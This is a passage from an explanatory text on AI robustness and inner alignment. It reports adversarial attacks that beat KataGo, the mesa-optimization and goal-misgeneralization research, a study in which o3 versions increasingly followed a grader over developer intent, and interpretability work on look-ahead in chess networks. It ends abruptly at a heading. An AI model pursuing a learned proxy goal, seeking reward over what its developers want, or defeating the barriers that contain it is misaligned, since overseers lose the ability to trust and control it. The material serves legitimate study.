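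### A strong Go program that loses to a weak one

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, combines a hand-programmed Monte Carlo tree search with a network trained through self-play. This makes it a good test of what explicit search can do with a learned evaluation. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo's code contains the scoring rules, so the written standard for winning is correct.

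In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a KataGo network from 2022. They could feed positions into the network and see its outputs, but had no access to its weights. Their program could only place stones or pass, like any player.

The attacking program trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to copy it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game against a superhuman opponent and learn little, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo. They switched to stronger versions as the attacker improved, and then let KataGo search more.

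The first attack worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, in positions where KataGo was behind under the rules it had trained on. When KataGo did not search, the attack won 99.9% of games. Training the attack took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it wouldn't pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should pass. In one such position, KataGo without the patch passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play and lost by 25.5. Whoever adds a rule by hand has to foresee the exceptions, just as with the written evaluation formulas.

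Training against the patched version produced a different attack. The attacker places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. Training this attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

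They also gave KataGo far more time. With a million visits per move, it lost 82% of 50 games against a program that loses to amateurs. With 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50. With so few games, the true loss rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties, but that is still more than half.

A person can do it too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, which would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. The method also worked against other Go programs. KataGo had been widely used since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these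 weaknesses before.

### Why the search misses the ring

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a losing game, and often collapsed just one move before its opponent captured the ring. This is the horizon effect again, with a network scoring positions instead of a piece table. While the capture lies outside the search tree, the search compares positions that the network wrongly scores as safe. Once the tree includes the capture, the score is right, but by then KataGo can no longer save the stones.

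Averaging doesn't cancel the errors, because they are all in the same direction. Nearly every position near the edge of the tree contains the same ring, and the network misjudges it each time. The policy network probably adds to the problem. If it gives a low probability to the moves that would save or capture the ring, the search rarely visits them.

The design of the attack supports this account. When the attacking program looked ahead, it assumed that KataGo would play its network's first choice without searching. KataGo did search in most of the test games, but the attacker won anyway. So in the positions that mattered, search apparently didn't change KataGo's moves enough to stop the attack.

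Self-play did not remove this weakness, even though it makes a program look for ways to beat itself. Wang and colleagues note that idealized forms of self-play provably lead to play that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo's opponent in training had the same blind spot, and if neither side tries to capture a ring, neither learns that rings are in danger. As a result, the attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

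### Defenses, from December 2022 to May 2024

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with a ring in them. This change worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 visits per move.

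Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer. A retrained attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the version from December 2023, still by capturing rings. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new method. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, then relied on the rule against repeating a board position to stop KataGo from taking a stone back. KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but the network didn't use it well.

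In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which surrounded larger, stretched-out rings. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even though KataGo was searching with 65,536 visits per move.

They also tried two defenses of their own. In the first, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker, trained with about a quarter as much compute as the final KataGo, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The differences between attacks looked minor to people, who could counter them all in much the same way. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring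 vulnerable.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighboring patches, and Wu had suggested that KataGo might judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at a professional level and won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. This rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues see self-play training as a likely remaining candidate.

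Defending against an attack that doesn't change took fairly little computing power, but new attacks kept working. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks used 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for less compute-intensive ways to generate many different attacks. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone is attacking it.

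All these win rates describe networks from 2022 to May 2024 and may not hold for later ones. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo but won the next two, according to the South Korean newspaper report *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). That report describes the second game as a long effort to protect Shin's lead, with no sign of a ring attack. The match gives some evidence of KataGo's strength under a handicap, but little about whether it still has the old weakness.

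### How far more search helped

In several of these experiments, the same attacker played the same network with different amounts of search:

| Network | Attacker's win rate with less search | With more search | Increase in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any defense | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | about 2,400 times |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | about 24 times |
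| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 16 times |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 8 times |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues. The 27% in the third row comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The last row refers to a new attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained with less than 5% of the defended network's compute.

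More search helped in every case, but by very different amounts. Before any defensive training, KataGo still lost most of its games with about 2,400 times as much search. After nine rounds of training, eight times as much search almost stopped the new attacker. One explanation is that search helps when the evaluation is roughly right but can't correct one that is wrong in the same way everywhere. However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because the attackers had also trained against different amounts of search. The original attacker had trained against as many as 131,072 visits per move. The May 2024 result also shows that a better attacker can again win more than half its games, even at 65,536 visits.

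KataGo's written rule for winning was correct throughout, but it applies only to finished games, and the two that Shin won lasted 299 and 221 moves. In the middle of a game, almost every line in the search stops long before the game would end, so the search uses the network's estimate instead of the rule. The old random playouts were crude, but they did reach the end of the game. The learned estimate is far better on average and makes KataGo superhuman, but in positions unlike those from self-play, the rule no longer corrects its errors.

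KataGo's failure looks like a mistake about the facts rather than a change of goal, by the test for whether a goal holds in unfamiliar situations. It kept choosing the moves its network scored as most likely to win, and the score fell as soon as the search reached the capture. But while the game was still undecided, the search relied on the network's estimate, so someone who had read only the rule for winning would have wrongly expected KataGo to protect its stones.

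## Goals that form during training: the mesa-optimization argument

KataGo's programmers wrote its search, and they know which of the network's outputs the search uses as a score. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues asked what would follow if training produced both a search and a score to guide it inside a network, without anyone having planned it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and called its internal score the mesa-objective. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and they were concerned that the mesa-objective might differ from the loss or reward the designers had chosen.

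### What makes something an optimizer

For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. Their example of a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Two networks could play identical moves in every game anyone has checked, even though only one of them searches and is therefore an optimizer.

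Their main illustration is evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes. Plants get by on reactions that evolution has tuned. People also make plans, but they plan for food, company and comfort, and hardly anyone plans for the frequency of their genes. A person who decides not to have children may be pursuing their own goals very competently while doing badly by evolution's standard. (Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive "intense scrutiny".)

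A trained system can therefore go wrong in two ways. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective capture what the designers want, which the CoastRunners score failed to do. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both faults at once.

### Why a good training score doesn't settle the goal

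Training selects networks by what they do. If θ stands for the weights and π for the behavior that the weights produce, the relationship looks like this for a mesa-optimizer that plans perfectly:

- training picks the θ whose π scores highest on the base objective;
- π is the behavior that scores highest on the mesa-objective contained in θ.

Training doesn't directly compare the mesa-objective with the base objective, so any mesa-objective that leads to the right behavior on the training data does equally well. Hubinger and colleagues call a network pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on that data but not elsewhere. In their example of mazes with red doors, an agent whose objective was to reach red things would be pseudo-aligned.

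Training sometimes can't distinguish between two goals even when the data show which one is rewarded. Suppose an agent earns a reward for light, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which always lights it ten seconds later. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can. An observer could work out that the reward comes from the lamp, because the reward arrives ten seconds after the press. But both agents behave the same way, so they get the same score.

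The same ambiguity remains even when every label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained on such labels to judge whether code is correct. It may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the human engineer would say. The two give different answers only on code that fools the engineer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes falling short of an objective, which happens when a network is too small or trains too briefly, from changing the objective itself. Training on a finite set of examples changes the objective, because far more functions fit the sample than fit the world it came from.

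Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways in which a cleaning robot could score highly while pursuing the wrong objective. If its objective is to sweep dusty floors, it cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. If its objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, it may start on the soil in a potted plant. If its objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, it will clean only until it learns enough physics to realize that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt.

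There is also reason to expect training to favor such substitutes, because pursuing them often takes less computation. A child whose only goal was to spread its genes would have to work out that injuries slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later before it had a reason to avoid stubbing its toe. Disliking pain gives it a reason without that calculation. Training also changes weights in small steps, each of which has to help by itself, so a network may become good at pursuing a substitute before it develops the ability to connect that substitute to the real objective.

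Once training ends, a network runs without its base objective, so even a perfect reward can't correct it if it is pseudo-aligned. Developers could keep training it during use, but Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP that the network would still have to act in each new situation before any correction arrived. That matters if the action does irreversible damage.

### Why training might produce a search at all

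So far the argument assumes that the network searches. To explain why it might, Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Training has a budget P of "optimization power", which they measure in bits, each bit halving the set of policies still under consideration. The environment consists of N situations, and each needs its own policy. Training can spend f(x) of the budget on building a search that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up. It spends the rest on tuning reflexes, and has to divide that among all N situations. The best amount of search is

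x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no larger than P.

If the budget P is 100 and f(x) = x², one more unit of search adds 1 to the total and takes 2x/N away from the tuning. The best x is therefore N/2, up to a limit of 10, where x² uses up the whole budget.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
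| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two situations, search makes almost no difference. With 20, the best plan is to put everything into search. Beyond 20, all that changes is how badly a network of pure reflexes would do.

Most of this result comes from dividing by N, which assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. If every situation called for the same policy, N would in effect be 1 and the best x would be 0.5. Chess falls in between, since a reflex against leaving the queen open to capture is useful in millions of positions. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague and depends on how finely one divides the environment.

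The model also assumes that a bit of search is worth exactly as much as a bit of tuning, and that a search is equally hard to build however many situations there are. The shape of f matters too. If f rose by a constant 5 per unit of x, the best x would be 0 for any N below 5 and would jump to its ceiling of 20 for any N above 5, so search would appear suddenly instead of growing. A network also has limited time to compute its answer, and if that time only allowed x = 3, more variety would not raise x any further. Finally, the model assumes that training finds the best split, although half a search algorithm may be useless and small steps might never lead to a whole one.

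Hubinger and colleagues also argue from compression. A program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. If training favors short descriptions, it might produce the general solver even when it has only one maze to learn from. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the idea that planning can work better than memorizing, and adds that this applies to networks that learn to predict the next word as well as to reinforcement learning.

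### Coding the search by hand

If programmers supply a search algorithm, learning another one would improve performance less. Hubinger and colleagues see a second advantage in that designers can then train the objective directly. They suggest combining a hand-coded planner with a model that learns to predict the reward. Training would penalize that model for every wrong prediction, even those that lead to good actions, whereas it wouldn't penalize a mesa-optimizer for a wrong objective as long as its actions were right. The designers also know which component holds the objective, so they don't have to look for it in the weights.

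They caution that this design does not guarantee that the system will pursue the right goal in new situations, because training does not fully determine how a learned model of the objective behaves on inputs unlike the training data. KataGo pairs a hand-coded search with an estimate trained directly on game results, and the ring attacks beat it by reaching positions where that estimate was wrong.

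They suspected that playing chess and Go well requires search, and that a chess network without a programmed search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays chess well without a programmed search, so researchers can now look inside networks of this kind to see whether they have learned one.

### The case for heuristics

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov disputed the argument from compression. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network to reduce the loss. The network has a fixed size and performs a fixed number of steps for each answer, so short programs have no special advantage. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it is in order, but that could take far too long to be useful. Human programmers like short programs because they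 are easy to write and check. Vendrov argued that search takes up computation that a network could have used for better heuristics, so training may well settle on "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

Evolution is then a poor guide to what networks will learn. The brain's design has to be encoded in a limited amount of DNA, which favors compact designs, and today's networks have no such limit. Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where a network might learn to search because no shortcut works.

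In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) replied that the critics had too crude a picture of search. Someone planning a grocery trip looks for a gap in their calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home. They don't list complete trips and score each one. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. It breaks problems into smaller ones of the same kind, so a network that had learned it could use it repeatedly. It can also produce its own heuristics by temporarily dropping constraints. For example, if the walls of a maze are ignored, the straight-line distance to the exit becomes a rough guide to which direction to try first. Such heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal, so they remain useful when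 the goal changes.

This changed Vendrov's mind considerably. Vendrov now thought the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong reason to expect some inner search, but held that reusing one procedure on smaller problems favors search only in recurrent networks, which can loop back through the same layers. The transformers behind chatbots don't loop within a single pass. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument. Training usually penalizes large weights, but small weights are not the same thing as a short description. Vendrov said that if networks contained a compact program, developers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of ten or more, but in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent.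 Vendrov agreed that this would be decisive if it held up.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a position between the two. A chess grandmaster with one second to move has no time for a proper tree search and plays on instinct shaped by years of slower calculation. The essay predicts that networks work similarly, using many heuristics that include pieces of search. A network with n layers that used each layer for one step of Monte Carlo tree search would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for heuristics. On this view, there is no moment at which a model becomes a mesa-optimizer. One of the essay's testable predictions is that networks trained on chess or mazes will not repeat a single clean procedure. A commenter pointed to evidence that transformers carry out something close to gradient descent on the examples in their input. If that evidence holds up, it would count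 against the essay's view.

Each side in this exchange explains why the outcome it predicts would be efficient, but efficiency depends on details of the architecture and the task that neither side had measured. Similarly, the toy model shows that variety can favor search under certain assumptions, but nobody has established what f(x) is for a real network.

### Experiments with wrong goals

Researchers can test whether agents learn wrong goals without settling that question. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers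 then placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

The reward was correct and the agent kept its skills, so the failure lay in the goal it had learned. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. The original levels had varied in many other ways, but the coin was always at the wall. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with a coin anywhere in it.

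Langosco and colleagues also examined which wrong goal the agent had learned, and got two answers. Their training method uses a value network to estimate future reward, but the policy network alone picks the actions. The value network gave high scores to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and its highest scores went to positions just before the wall. If the policy had learned the same goal, the agent would have stopped there. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Anyone who had read the agent's goal off its value network would have made the wrong prediction. (Leela and KataGo do consult theirs when they search.)

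In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it. The designers may have wanted the agent to seek lines, but it had no way to learn that because the training reward didn't distinguish between color and shape.

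These agents mostly had no training examples that could have corrected them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) ran a harder test by including some. In one of its three grid worlds, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The share of levels with the cheese elsewhere varied from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

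They first proved that a small share may not be enough. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never reaches a perfect score, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible result, it may produce this mouse. In use, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse could fail almost every time.

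The experiments supported this. In both the cheese-in-the-corner task and a more complex task with keys and chests, agents given ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In a third task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough.

The researchers compared this with training on levels chosen because the agent has high regret on them, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. The corner-seeking mouse's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it isn't, so the method keeps training it on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. They proved that an agent within a given margin of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within that margin of the best score on any mix of the available levels.

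Real training methods fell short of the theorem but did better than the fixed mix in most cases. With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right behavior when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest version did so in all three tasks at every share above zero that the researchers tried, but it relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible score for each level, which developers seldom have. Without such a program, a method has to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent rarely did well on the unusual levels by chance, so the estimates of its regret there were too low, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

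The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels and some way of generating them. When the training mix had no levels that separated the two goals, the method could succeed only if its random edits could create some. Whoever builds the simulator therefore has to include the relevant difference, even if they don't know it is relevant.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) brought the same question to language models, citing the coin as a famous case of right outputs for wrong reasons. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more often. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can make models more reward-seeking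 as training goes on. Because the researchers planted these beliefs, the study measures what the models do when they believe the two conflict, not how often they believe this in ordinary use.

More varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which this happens because a habit that earns reward in one task doesn't help in the next. This resembles the effect of N in the 2019 model. It also fits the CoinRun results, where the levels that helped were those in which the wrong goal no longer earned reward. Reward-seeking, by definition, earns reward in every training task, so adding more tasks doesn't select against it.

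### Whether a wrong goal needs a search

Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and one of their agents shows why that matters. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. The ratio was reversed in the test, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half were useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

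Matthew Barnett, who first suggested this task, argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* that a small network could behave like this without any search, by following a wall until a key came into view and then moving toward the key. Such a network is not an optimizer under the 2019 definition, even though it has clearly learned the wrong goal. Barnett doubted that people fit the definition either, although they are its standard example. People usually consider three or four options at most when making a decision, and it is far from clear that the brain compares them against an explicit objective. *Searching for Search* goes further and argues that researchers don't really know what "search" covers.

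In the next essay, *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett imagines a lunar lander whose landing pad was always red in training. The lander follows a few rules, such as firing one thruster harder when red ground is to its left. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the rules steer the lander into the crater. Hubinger answered that such a list of rules is just an objective with several cases. Hubinger also thought a system would probably still need optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk, but was "pretty uncertain about that". Someone objected that if any list of rules counts as an objective, then a calculator has one too.

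In the discussion under Barnett's first essay, one of Hubinger's co-authors conceded more, separating two claims in the 2019 paper. The co-author was happy to drop the claim that capable agents are best described as optimizers. The other claim, that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward that selected it, holds under any account of goals that distinguishes the two. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger defends the narrower definition on the grounds that behavior in training can't show how a network will generalize. When two networks have the same score, which one training produces depends on the training process's bias toward some internal structures over others, and nobody can estimate that bias without saying what the structures are.

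Another commenter used prisoners as an analogy. Alice spends every waking moment planning an escape. Carol reads and socializes, and would leave only if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. Bob is psychologically closer to Carol, but a prison architect should plan for him as if he were Alice. Five barriers that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, because they would all have to fail by coincidence, whereas Bob will look for a way to make them fail together. So a system that is mostly heuristics could still be dangerous if it searches for a small part of the time.

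The basic worry, then, requires only that a system generalize wrongly, which CoinRun and its successors demonstrate without settling how the agents work internally. Search would make a wrong goal more serious, because a planner could pursue it in situations it had never seen, whereas the lander's rules stop working outside the conditions it was trained on. Search might also make the goal easier to find. If a network stores an objective in one place and plans toward it, researchers could in principle read it there and perhaps replace it, but a bundle of heuristics may have no such place. Barnett warned people who build tools for reading networks that a tool designed to extract an objective could find nothing in the key-collecting agent, and that this would not be evidence that the agent's behavior was safe.

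## What researchers have found inside game-playing networks

Researchers can settle the argument over learned search only by looking inside trained networks. An obvious one to examine is the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores. It plays without a search algorithm, so any lookahead must happen in its weights.

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to score each legal move in each position. This would take about 24 years on a single machine and produced 15.3 billion scored moves. Memorizing them would not be enough to play well, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. The researchers also tested the network on 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from a position in the training data. It played the whole solution correctly in 95.4% of the puzzles,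 compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero using search.

A search would help with some of the network's weaknesses. Its rating was 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs on the same site. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign hopeless positions that the network might have failed to win, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time and draw the game. The researchers added a check for this, but it looks only one move ahead.

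A network's playing strength doesn't show what kind of calculation it uses. Ruoss and colleagues noted that a network might use successive layers as steps of a search, and they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. The 2-layer version solved about 55% of a smaller set of puzzles, the 8-layer version about 80% and the 16-layer version about 81%. Using 32 layers brought no further gain. Extra layers would help a network that searched layer by layer, but they would also help one that built complicated heuristics out of simple ones.

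### Future moves in Leela's activations

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's policy network without the engine's programmed search. Each of the network's 15 layers produces 768 numbers, called activations, for every square of the board and passes them to the next layer. Each layer also has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. The probability of a move depends on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on those moves' squares.

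In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. A black pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead here, information about the checkmate should be stored at h4 before anyone has moved.

They tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. First they altered a detail of the puzzle, for example by removing a piece, and recorded the network's activations on the altered board. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with the recorded ones. If the winning move's probability dropped, that square had held information the network needed. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's output but barely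 affected that of a smaller, weaker Leela network, which helped them identify what the stronger network was doing beyond simple heuristics.

The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the late layers. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square stood out. Overwriting it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a drop of this size would take a move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

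Ablation is a cruder tool that sets part of a network to zero to see what changes. Jenner and colleagues noticed that one attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's, much as a player works back from a checkmate to the sacrifice that allows it. They zeroed the single number that controls this route, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

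Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for the other pieces. Blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for the wrong pieces had little effect.

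Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads a particular fact from a network's activations, like the classifiers that detected chess concepts in Maia-2. It correctly identified the third move's landing square in 92% of puzzles. Because a probe can sometimes work out the answer by itself, they also trained one on a copy of Leela with random weights, and it was right only 15% of the time. Probes show only that information is available in a network, but the patching and ablation results support the claim that Leela uses it.

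The evidence for look-ahead is strong, but it comes from unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the rest. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so their results don't show that the network compares alternatives, as a search must.

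*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to puzzles with longer solutions. The fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Probes could also recover some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and Cruz judges this to be near the network's limit.

How well the look-ahead works depends heavily on the pattern of moves. Attention head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. If the opponent's reply lands on a different square, no single head has a strong effect. The fifth move's square matters a lot when the opponent has just captured the piece the player moved last, but hardly at all when the fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved. In a textbook search, the opponent's replies are as important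 as the player's own moves. But when a reply landed on a square that no other move used, patching that square had no significant direct effect. Probes could still read these replies, so the network may use them less directly.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Interfering with the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other, and Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. Considering several lines is closer to a search, but the experiment doesn't show a score that the network uses to compare them. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that a chess network would not repeat one clean procedure, and the dependence on move patterns fits that prediction.

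### Winning moves that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues looked only at puzzles that Leela's network solved. Sandmann and colleagues asked why it fails some of the others. They used the logit lens, which feeds the activations after a given layer directly into the network's output stage, skipping the later layers. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

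Researchers had each layer of a chess-playing network compete in a tournament using the moves it preferred. The rating was 351 before the first layer, 993 by layer 5 and only 1082 by layer 10. It then climbed to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 at the final output. The preferred move can also change between layers. In one puzzle, the network's first choice in layers 9 and 10 was a queen check that loses the queen. In layer 12 it was a rook move, and only after that did the network settle on the correct knight sacrifice.

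In other puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but fell in rank in later layers. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 that the weaker network couldn't solve, along with 23,601 comparable puzzles that Leela's network did solve. To rule out lucky guesses, they required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later winning moves after the first move was played. Almost half the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks but studied the causes in only one network.

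They repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed, which would be the simplest explanation. By these measures, look-ahead works much as usual. The third move's landing square again had an outsized effect, and zeroing the same number in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

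Look-ahead may not have produced all of the lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Zeroing the number in L12H12 knocked the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other numbers. Adding a second head raised the share to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on look-ahead's role, because the information can take other routes, but they are also consistent with some solutions coming from pattern recognition.

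The moves that the network dropped have a lot in common. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they needed a scale for things like king safety, and they took one from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version that still had a written evaluation. For each layer they calculated

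preference for a concept = Σ (probability of a move × change in the concept's score after that move)

Suppose a sacrifice raises the danger to the enemy king by 40 points and a quiet move leaves it unchanged. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70% has a preference of 28 (70% of 40), and one that gives it 20% has a preference of 8. In real positions, the early and middle layers favored threats and attacks on the enemy king. The late layers put more and more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

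### Steering against safe play

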